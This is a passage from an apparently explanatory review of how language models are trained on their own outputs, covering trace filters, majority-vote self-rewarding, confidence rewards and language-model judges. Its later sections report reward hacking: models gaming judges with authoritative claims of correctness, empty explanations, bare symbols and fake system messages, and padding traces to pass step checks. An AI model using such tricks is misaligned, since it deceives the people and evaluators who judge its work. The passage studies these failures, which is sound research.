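Among traces with right answers, 84.1% passed the arithmetic check, 87.2% the consistency check and 91.8% the constraints. If the failures were unrelated, 67.3% would pass all three, and about 66% did. A trace that failed one check was therefore no more likely to fail another. If bad reasoning caused most failures, we would expect them to cluster in the same traces. This pattern is consistent with each check mostly catching its own kind of problem and raising its own false alarms.

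Zhang also used direct preference optimisation to train a version of the model to prefer traces that passed every check over traces that reached the right answer but failed one. The two kinds of trace were evidently hard to tell apart, because by the end of training the model favoured the passing trace in 63% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 91.2%, only 0.2 points higher than without this training.

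Some lucky guesses also pass the step checks. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model correctly counted three programmes with both mathematics courses. For programmes with only algebra, it chose one more course from the remaining three, although the student needs two more, and it made the same mistake for geometry. The total of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 is still right, because there are three ways to choose either one or two courses from three. The mistake is in the plan, so recomputing the sum would not reveal it.

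A language model could check both the plan and the arithmetic, but showing it the right answer may not help. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find steps with three types of error, with and without the answer. Seeing the answer made a significant difference in only one of the 12 comparisons, and that difference was tiny.

### The effect of short outputs

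Zhang limited traces to 1,536 tokens in training and 2,048 in testing, which is very short for a reasoning model. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what is probably the same model with a much higher limit, and it scored 97.8% on MATH-500 using about 6,500 tokens per problem. So most of the failures behind Zhang's starting score of 45.5% were probably unfinished traces.

Part of the gap between filtered and unfiltered training may also come from trace length. The answer check removes most unfinished traces, so the model learns mainly from ones that finish within the limit. The unfiltered set includes unfinished traces, which can teach the model to keep running over the limit.

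Length could also explain some of VSI's lead over the answer check. The consistency and constraint checks have more chances to find a problem in a longer trace, so the traces they accept may be shorter on average. Repeating the experiment with a higher token limit would show how much of the lead remains.

### Ways to game the step checks

A trace with no readable equations passes the arithmetic check automatically, so a model could learn to do its sums in words or leave them out. The filter slightly favours such traces, because about a fifth of the traces with right answers and readable arithmetic failed the check in round one.

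The model didn't do this. In round one, about 22% of traces with right answers had no readable equations. By round five, the share had fallen to 11.6% under VSI and 20.9% under the answer check, and had risen to 28.7% with no filter.

But traces also had more equations on average under VSI, 5.8 compared with 4.4 under the answer check. Extra equations make the 80% threshold easier to meet. A trace with one error in four equations fails, but adding "5 × 1 = 5" raises its score to 80%. The higher average could mean that the model was showing its work more fully, or that the filter was selecting padded traces. Zhang reports that the share of right-answer traces passing all the checks rose over the rounds and treats this as a sign of better reasoning. That share would rise in either case, because the same checks chose the training data. Test accuracy is better evidence because it depends only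 on the answers.

### When a stricter filter leaves too little data

An older experiment tested lucky guesses more directly. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, had a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solve multiple-choice questions about dates, and kept the 170 traces with right answers. They read all 170 and found faulty or misleading reasoning in 47 (28%). They then trained smaller GPT-3 models on three sets.

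| Training set | Traces | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces with right answers | 170 | 38.7% | 60.4% |
| Only those with sound reasoning | 123 | 28.8% | 55.0% |
| Random selection with right answers | 123 | 18.9% | 50.5% |

Removing the lucky guesses made both students worse because it left them with less data. When the sets were the same size, the sound traces beat the random selection. So lucky guesses helped, but less than sound traces did. The scores are consistent with a test set of 111 questions, so each of the larger student's differences from the middle row is only five or six questions. The smallest student, with 0.3 billion parameters, scored 17.1% on every set, which is close to guessing.

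VSI had far more data to spare, since even its strictest filter left about four traces per problem. This may be why Zhang's stricter filter helped and Ho and colleagues' did not.

*Hint Tuning* reports a similar loss of accuracy from filtering by answer. The method aims to shorten a reasoning model's traces. For each problem, it finds how much of the trace a non-reasoning model needs to answer correctly, and trains the reasoning model on that part. Fan and colleagues compared training on all 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 whose answers were correct. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 50.0% with the full set and 43.3% with the filtered one. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, it was 53.3% and 33.3%.

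The filter removed more than half of the data, and the traces it removed were disproportionately long attempts at hard problems. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the filtered one. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of correctness with the effects of dataset size and difficulty.

The comparison is also very noisy. Each competition has 30 problems, so the differences are only two and six problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the full method scored 32.7% on HMMT 2025, about the same as the filtered set's 33.3% in the smaller test. On AIME 2025, the model scored well below its original 73.3% after training on either set.

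### Wrong answers from a stronger model

Chandra and colleagues controlled for dataset size. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each problem, then built one training set from solutions with right answers and another from solutions with wrong ones. Where human solutions existed, they used them to make a third set of the same size. The table shows the best test accuracy that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, reached after training on each set. MBPP is a set of short programming problems. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

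| Task | Traces per set | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 594 | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | not always equal | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP | 354 | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | 7,131 | none available | 16% | 36% |

Students trained on traces with wrong answers did better than students trained on human solutions on every task that had both, most likely because of the style of the writing. At the start of training on MATH, the student's average loss per token was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces, so the traces were much easier for it to predict. Rephrasing the human solutions with the 27-billion-parameter model, without changing the mathematics, raised the student's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20%. The same rephrasing raised a 9-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 30% to 37%, which was higher than with either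 set of model-written traces.

Measuring the value of an answer filter requires comparing traces with right and wrong answers from the same model. Training on the right traces worked better on three of the four tasks, by a wide margin on Countdown, where each operation has to be exact. GSM8K was the exception, but its two sets covered different problems. The wrong traces came only from problems that the larger model sometimes failed, while the right ones were sampled at random from nearly all the problems. The benefit of training on harder problems may have offset the errors in the wrong traces.

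An answer check is also an imperfect test of whether the reasoning is sound. The researchers read ten traces by Gemma-2-27B with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. A student can learn a lot from a solution that sets up the problem well but makes a slip in the last line.

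Thoroughly bad reasoning does more damage. The researchers had the larger model write flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and wrong answers, and mixed these with traces that reached the right answer. The student's accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when they made up a quarter of the set, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when every trace was flawed. This supports Zhang's assumption that models learn bad reasoning from bad examples. But these traces were much worse than most lucky guesses, and the student trained for only one round.

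### Training on unfiltered output

Two methods improve models without checking answers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced one of them, simple self-distillation, in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. A model writes one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. The researchers remove only empty responses and one-line stubs, then fine-tune the model on the rest. One round raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-30B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 42.4% to 55.3%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from 54.5% to 57.8%.

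The proposed explanation is that training teaches the model to avoid unlikely tokens where they do harm. At some points in a program only one token makes sense, and a small chance of choosing another at each point adds up. If a program has 200 such points and the model chooses the right token 99% of the time, it gets all 200 right in 13% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy at each point to 99.8%, it gets all 200 right in 67% of attempts.

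Lowering the sampling temperature would also suppress these errors, but it would make the model less likely to try different approaches at points where several are reasonable. The researchers instead sampled the training solutions at a high temperature while excluding the least likely tokens. Part of the training loss at each token is then

−log(probability the model gives to the tokens that were not excluded)

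If the model gives those tokens 90% of its probability, this part is about 0.11, and it falls to zero as the excluded tokens lose their share. Changing the original model's temperature gave at most 43.5%, so better sampling settings alone don't explain the gain. Pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger increase than for pass@1, which suggests that the model kept a useful variety of approaches.

In one test, the researchers sampled training solutions at a very high temperature without excluding any tokens, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on them still raised pass@1 to 48.1%, provided the trained model excluded unlikely tokens when it wrote its answers. Correct solutions therefore can't be the main source of that gain.

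*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats unfiltered training many times. In its method, SePT, the latest model writes one solution to each of 128 problems, trains on all 128 solutions, and then writes the next batch. Sampling starts at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens more common. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.6, a token with an 80% chance against a single alternative appears about 91% of the time. Training on these samples is a form of sharpening, which strengthens wrong preferences as well as right ones.

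On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 rose from 22.7% at its best fixed temperature to 39.5%. When the researchers kept the sampling temperature at 1 throughout, it reached only 19.3%. Two of the nine starting models clearly improved on a combined score for 1, 8 and 32 attempts. For the other seven, the difference could have been due to chance.

Refreshing the data also helped. A student trained on new samples from the original model scored 40.7% on MATH-500, while one trained on its own updated samples scored 65.0%. On training responses sampled at the same low temperature, the share with a readable final answer rose from 81% for the original model to 95% for the trained one, and the share with the correct answer rose from 37% to 49%. If accuracy among readable answers had stayed the same, the increase in readable answers would account for about half of the gain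 in correct answers, so learning to finish with a clear answer was probably an important part of the improvement.

### Reconciling the results

One round of unfiltered training can help even when repeated rounds do harm. In Zhang's experiment, the unfiltered model improved from 80.5% to 82.1% in round one and fell below its starting point only in round three. SePT showed a similar pattern in programming. With sampling temperatures just above 1, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's combined score rose from 54.3% to 55.6% after 16 batches, which could be due to chance, but had dropped to 26.6% after 64. A run with lower temperatures ended about 23 points higher, though still below the starting score. The gains from simple self-distillation came from a single round, so they don't conflict with VSI's collapse.

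SePT's results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with that collapse, because the model kept improving after training many times on its own unfiltered output. SePT's clearest gains came from models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and often failed to give a readable answer. The sampling schedule also mattered. Zhang's model, by contrast, had already learned to reason at length, and the short token limit cut off many of its traces.

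The scores also depend on how the model is tested. Zhang used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely token, so learning to avoid unlikely tokens doesn't raise the score. The tests of the two unfiltered methods sampled tokens at random, so their scores reflect this improvement.

Whether wrong answers help also depends on which model generated the traces. Gemma-2-27B's failed solutions still contained better reasoning than a 2-billion-parameter student could produce, whereas GLM-4.6 got much worse at agent tasks after training on its own unfiltered attempts.

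When the training sets were the same size and written by the same model, students usually learned more from traces with right answers than from traces with wrong ones, and more from traces with sound steps than from a random selection of traces with right answers. Filtered sets did worse than unfiltered ones when they contained fewer traces or fewer hard problems. Sampling more attempts at the hard problems, as in ReST-EM, or repairing failed attempts, as in SPLICE, can restore much of that coverage without adding wrong answers to the training set.

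## Self-Rewarded Training: when majority vote supplies the answers

In Zhang's five-round experiment, choosing training traces by majority vote worked almost as well as choosing them by the true answers. Shafayat and colleagues rely on the vote much more heavily in Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), where agreement with it is the reward for reinforcement learning. They take a new vote at every training step, so the model being trained generates both the solutions and the answers used to grade them.

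### How SRT works

Each training step has four parts.

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one for each problem as the pseudo-label.
3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The algorithm updates the model once on these rewards.

Solutions without a readable answer don't vote. SRT costs no more than ordinary reinforcement learning, which also samples dozens of solutions per problem.

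The method depends on the majority vote being right more often than a single solution. It often is, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other while right ones agree. Shafayat and colleagues found that the vote was more accurate on all three of their test sets.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31 solutions to the same problem. They used three training sets: 17,398 competition problems from DAPO, 12,000 problems from MATH, and 919 AIME problems from before 2024. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another American mathematics competition.

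### Early gains and collapse

At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the original model's accuracy, whichever training set it used. On the MATH and AIME sets, it matched the best results of training with true answers. On DAPO, accuracy rose just as quickly at first, but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached.

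At 16 problems per step, the model had seen only 6,400 to 9,600 DAPO problems by then. The decline began before it had seen the whole set once, so repeated problems can't be the cause. On MATH, the collapse came after more than two passes through the data, or over 1,500 steps. The AIME run looks stable, but its ten passes amount to only about 570 steps, so it may have been too short to collapse.

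During the collapse on DAPO, the training reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped as test accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens and "1". One problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (the answer is 8). The original model started by working out the range of squares, while the collapsed model wrote "espionage" and a boxed 1.

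### How a vote reinforces a wrong answer

Suppose 45% of a model's solutions to a problem give wrong answer A, 35% give right answer B, and the rest are scattered among other answers. The table shows each answer's advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward.

| Answer | Share of solutions | Advantage under voting | Advantage with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 45% | +0.55 | −0.35 |
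| B (right) | 35% | −0.45 | +0.65 |
| Others (wrong) | 20% | −0.45 | −0.35 |

When a model's most common answer, A, is wrong and a less common answer, B, is correct, training on the majority vote makes A more likely and B less likely. If B had been the most common answer, training on the vote would have given the same rewards as training on the correct answer.

The effect compounds with each round of training. If each round doubles the odds of the leading answer, A's share rises from 45% to 62%, 77%, 87%, 93% and 96% over five rounds, while B's falls from 35% to about 2%. *SIMIT* (2026) proves that when the majority answer is wrong, this kind of update lowers the right answer's probability below its starting value.

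Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case of two possible answers. If the model gives the right one with probability ρ, above one half, the chance that a vote among m samples goes wrong is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

For ρ = 0.7, this limit is 7.7% with 32 samples and 0.6% with 64. But for ρ = 0.3, the same percentages are upper limits on the chance that the vote is right, so extra samples make a wrong label more likely.

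### Why the leading answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that under a voting reward, the probability of the most common answer converges to 1. They assume that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that every update makes it more likely. Let pₖ be its probability in round k, and let β be the weight of the KL penalty. If the model trained to the optimum on that round's labels, the new probability would be

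pₖ₊₁ = pₖ e^(1/β) / (pₖ e^(1/β) + 1 − pₖ)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) each round (a factor of 2 in the doubling example above), so the total probability of all other answers shrinks geometrically towards zero. A real training step goes only part of the way to the optimum, so convergence takes longer.

The majority answer can change, though. If the model answers A 45% of the time and B 35%, B gets more votes than A in roughly 23% of groups of 32, and training then reinforces B. A similar convergence theorem in *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids this complication by using exact average updates, which have no sampling noise.

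Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the role of luck in *The Race Is Decided Early!*. When two answers start close together, a few early votes largely decide which one wins. In one of their simulations, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. B therefore has some chance of winning early on, but almost none once A is far ahead.

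If every problem kept its original majority answer, a model's accuracy on the training problems could rise no higher than its initial majority-vote accuracy. To go further, it would have to learn something from one problem that helps with another. Small experiments by He and colleagues, which rewarded confidence instead of votes, showed signs of both effects. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, and its most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three. They then trained it separately on six problems where the highest-reward solution was usually wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

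### How one answer spreads to every problem

The convergence result applies to each problem separately. Convergence alone would produce a model that always gives the same answer to a particular problem but gives different answers to different problems. SRT's model instead ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every problem is an optimal strategy under SRT. If a model's solutions agree with the majority 60% of the time, it earns an average reward of 0.6. A model that always answers "1" earns the full reward of 1, because its solutions always agree with the majority. If the reward were based on true answers, that model would earn it only on problems whose answer is 1.

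The KL penalty should discourage such a large change, but its weight in SRT was only 0.001. At that weight, raising the reward from 0.6 to 1 would outweigh the penalty unless the divergence for a response exceeded 400. He et al. tuned the penalty, the sampling temperature, the batch size and the number of samples for several label-free rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination they found still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

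The stock answer probably first emerges on hard problems. Suppose 3 of 32 solutions to a hard problem give the answer "1" and the other 29 all give different answers. Then "1" wins the vote with 9% of the solutions, and each of the three gets an advantage of about +0.91, much more than A's +0.55 in the earlier example. Small numbers such as 0 and 1 are natural guesses, so they could win this way on many unrelated problems. Since training on every problem updates the same parameters, the updates would add up to a general preference for that number. Nobody has traced this process step by step, but it would explain why SRT collapsed sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems.

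### Which models collapsed

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested voting on more models and subjects. They took the majority answer from 16 solutions and trained on the first eight of those solutions. They also tested self-certainty, which rewards the model for being confident and is explained in the next part.

| Model and subject | Voting | Self-certainty |
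|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Improved and stayed stable | Collapsed after about 200 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | Improved | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Improved, then collapsed after 500 steps | Collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | Got worse as its reward rose | Got worse as its reward rose |

Only the model with extra pretraining on mathematics benefited from voting without collapsing. The paper's appendix says in one place that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 collapsed in science, but the appendix's example solutions come from the 3-billion-parameter version.

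Those examples, from step 846, look different from SRT's collapsed outputs. One problem was to find how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 0.2 moles × 342 grams per mole = 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction that grows with speed. The model derived the right formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. Each solution earned the full reward because all the other solutions to the same problem also answered 0.

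In these two cases, the model could still solve the problem and had only learned to report a different answer. Its reasoning was sound but its final answer was wrong, which is the reverse of a lucky guess.

Rahman and colleagues also found that training a model further before reinforcement learning can make voting work. Starting from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, they fine-tuned one copy on reasoning traces for 43,500 mathematics problems and another on only the final solutions to the same problems. Voting then improved the copy trained on traces but not the other. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning on traces increased the gains. The reinforcement learning used no labels, but the fine-tuning before it used traces that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had written and the researchers had filtered for correct answers.

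### Confidence as the reward

Voting needs answers that a program can compare. Self-certainty doesn't, because it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. For a response of T tokens, the reward is

r = (1/T) Σ D(U‖pₜ)

where pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is higher when the model strongly favours a few tokens. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 25% each score 0. A distribution of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.43, and one of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores 2.08.

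He et al. compared self-certainty with voting and three other confidence rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the DAPO problems. Self-certainty and voting held up best, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Rewarding the total probability of a response made the model write very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy, or little uncertainty about the next token, made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

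These results for self-certainty are better than those of Rahman and colleagues, who saw it collapse in every setup. The two studies used different models, and He and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each reward, while Rahman and colleagues mostly used the defaults. Tuning can apparently delay the collapse, but the longer runs suggest that it doesn't prevent it.

### Training on the test problems

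Since SRT needs no labels, a developer can also run it on the test problems before the model answers them. Shafayat and colleagues found that this training slightly improved the accuracy of a majority vote among 32 solutions, with larger gains on larger test sets. Another group independently developed the same idea and named it test-time reinforcement learning.

Accuracy didn't collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. With 16 problems per step, the model sees each problem about every two steps and soon gives the same answer to it every time. All the advantages are then zero, so learning stops before the model starts giving a single answer to every problem. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the model's answers still vary, so learning continues. He et al. likewise found that small datasets prevented collapse, and they recommend training on test problems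 as a safe use of these rewards.

It is safe in that average accuracy holds up, but it can still make individual answers worse. If the problem with the 45–35 split is in the test, the chance that a single solution is right will probably fall from 35% to nearly zero. A user who sampled the original model several times would have seen the disagreement and known to doubt the answer, but after training, nearly every solution gives A.

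### Early stopping, frozen labels and easy problems

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse. The first was early stopping. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to decide when to stop. Early stopping preserves the gains made so far, but the model still does worse than one trained with true answers.

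In the second approach, the researchers took the original model's majority vote on every problem before training, stored the results, and trained against them. This was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT at its best. A model that answers "1" to everything is then rewarded only on problems where the stored label is 1.

Some stored labels are wrong, but Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that models can tolerate this. They replaced a share of the true answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50%. The main disadvantage of frozen labels is that they can't improve as the model does, but updating them brought little benefit in SRT.

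The third approach was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers chose these problems either by how often the original model solved them, which requires true answers, or by the share of votes the most common answer received, which doesn't. With either selection, the model avoided collapse over three passes and did about as well as one trained with true answers on the full dataset. A Qwen3-14B model that had collapsed on the full set also avoided collapse on these problems.

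Three passes through a third of the data take about as many steps as one pass through all of it, so the easy-problem runs continued well beyond the point where SRT peaked on DAPO. But the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little disagreement among the model's answers to learn from. The easy problems may have slowed the collapse by slowing all learning, and Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse. They call the method a curriculum, but the model never moved on to the harder problems.

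### Co-rewarding: a second view of the problem

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests three versions of a method meant to keep the labels up to date without letting the model directly grade its own current answers.

Co-rewarding-I has the model solve each problem and a rephrased copy of it, then uses the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. An answer that depends on the wording of one version gets less reward because it is less likely to win the vote on the other.

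Co-rewarding-II takes the vote from a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher. After each step,

teacher = α · previous teacher + (1 − α) · current model

where the equation averages the models' parameters and α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.99, for example, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current model in one step. If the current model then stayed the same, the teacher would cover 63% of the distance in 100 steps. In the actual method, α increases during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. Co-rewarding-III combines the rephrased problems with the teacher.

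The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Self-certainty | 80.2% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 15.7% |
| Voting | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Co-rewarding-I | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Co-rewarding-II | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
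| Co-rewarding-III | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

All three versions beat plain voting on the first three benchmarks and did slightly worse on AIME 2024. They also beat training with true answers on GSM8K, but this probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. A model that solves 72% of MATH-500 should do well on GSM8K, so its starting score of 27.8% suggests that it often failed to format its answers as expected. The validation curves are better evidence for the method because they stayed stable, while those for the other label-free rewards collapsed.

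Rephrasing the problem and using a slow teacher both make it harder for a model to settle on a stock answer, because a model that starts to favour "0" gets no reward for it until the answers to the other version, or the teacher's votes, are also "0". Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the benefit as making trivial solutions more difficult to reach. But neither method rules out the stock answer, because a model that answers "0" to both versions of every problem still gets full marks. A teacher that follows the model will also eventually vote for "0" if the model keeps giving that answer for long enough.

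### Adding a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how many ground-truth answers a self-scoring model needs. Their method, RLME, replaces the majority vote with a question to an evaluator, which can be the model in training. The evaluator reads the model's solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "Yes".

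When Qwen3-4B-Base evaluated itself, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with true answers. When the researchers trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four different evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

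They then included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%, which would be about 75 problems.

The logarithm may explain part of this. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 80% to 99% when the evaluator isn't given the true answer, which adds 0.21 to the reward. When the evaluator is given the true answer and the model's answer is wrong, the phrase lowers the probability from 80% to 1%, which subtracts 4.38. If 10 of every 100 problems include the true answer, the phrase gains about 19 points and loses 44. If only one does, the phrase gains 21 points and loses about 4, so it should still increase the total reward. The near-stability at 1% therefore needs another explanation. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few known answers anchor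 the evaluator's standard of correctness, but they did not test this.

The same remedy might help SRT, where a developer could replace the vote with the true answer on a few problems, but these experiments don't test it. Freezing also affects voting and evaluation differently, because new wording from the model can't change a stored vote but can still change a frozen evaluator's output. In RLME, accuracy eventually declined under two of the frozen evaluators too.

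## Language-model judges and how training exploits their errors

An essay or a legal opinion has no short final answer that a program could check or a majority vote could settle, so training a model on such tasks usually requires a language model as the judge. Unlike majority voting, which fails when a model's wrong answers agree, a judge fails when it accepts a bad response. Because the judge reads the whole response, a model can raise its score by changing how it writes. In most of the experiments below, the judge stays fixed while the model trains, but DeepSeekMath-V2, the subject of the next section, trains its judge alongside the generator.

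### Higher scores without training

Scores can become inflated even when nobody trains the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write essays, then used a second prompt to have the same model score them and suggest improvements. The model revised each essay using this feedback. Human readers scored the essays by the same criteria, and the model's scores rose above the human scores over the revisions.

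The same thing can happen when a loop rewrites a model's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly edits the prompt of an agent that reviews contracts, and keeps the edits that score best. One judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave certain legal keywords a lot of weight. The optimiser then made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

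Wahi also rewrote the scoring instructions for a judge of code quality four times, but the judge's agreement with the reference scores did not improve. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, instead of after, then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. These figures come from single runs on small test sets, and another model supplied most of the reference scores for code.

### Which flaw a model finds first

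Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly against a judge than prompt editing does, because it updates the model after every batch of scored responses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tries to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first.

Their judges had the fairly easy task of comparing the model's answer with a known correct answer. Even so, judges of this kind sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. The researchers studied 14 kinds of these responses, including bare symbols, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, text that imitates a system message, and opening phrases with no work after them.

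Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. The researchers combined the two conditions in a quantity called exposure:

exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the model's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those responses. Exposure is therefore the expected number of responses per step that follow the pattern and are rewarded.

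In one run, the model wrote 256 responses per step. About 2.13% of its responses claimed with an air of authority that the answer was correct, and the judge accepted such claims on 61% of problems. Another 0.59% offered an empty explanation of why the answer was correct, and the judge accepted those on 90% of problems. The exposures were

- authoritative claims: 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256 ≈ 3.33
- empty explanations: 0.0059 × 0.90 × 256 ≈ 1.36

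The empty explanations fooled the judge more easily than the authoritative claims did, but the model exploited the authoritative claims first. A formula fitted to earlier runs had predicted this would happen around step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. It happened at step 60.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such responses unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original version fitted any of the 14 kinds. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns. They made three such starting models and rotated how common each pattern was, so that a pattern common in one model was rare in another.

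They then trained these models with GRPO against seven judges. Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges with three starting models and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Another nine tested the other three judges on hard problems. The last three were controls with no planted patterns, and none showed gaming within 300 steps. The experiment can therefore show which flaw a model exploits first once it has started writing such patterns, but not how often a model would start writing them on its own.

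In all 12 runs where gaming took hold, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure favoured one pattern while one of its two factors favoured the other. The model first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure in all six.

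A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether models would game it. One verifier judged 97.9% of the model's ordinary responses correctly, yet models gamed it in all three training runs on hard problems. The model its developers built it from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but models gamed it in only one run. Larger judges can have such flaws too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released this year, accepted a response made only of symbols on 84.7% of problems, although it rejected nearly everything else.

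Patching one flaw doesn't help much. When the researchers added a rule that rejected the first pattern a model had exploited, the model exploited a different one, only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

Exposure also predicts only the first flaw. Once a pattern makes up most of each group, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. A second pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the first. In all six runs where a second pattern spread, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

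### Why only hard problems led to gaming

All the gaming happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. No pattern became common on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven. The judges were equally strict on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns on each.

The explanation lies in how GRPO compares the responses in a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

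√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the judges that models gamed accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. At these rates, an accepted response gets an advantage of 1.81 on a hard problem and 0.70 on an easy one, so a trick that the judge accepts counts about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

A rejected trick has a negative advantage, so training reinforces a trick on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's other responses. If the judge accepts a trick 61% of the time, the trick does much better than the average response to a hard problem and slightly worse than the average response to an easy one. Training would encourage it on the hard set and mildly discourage it on the easy set. The two sets differed somewhat in where their problems came from, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

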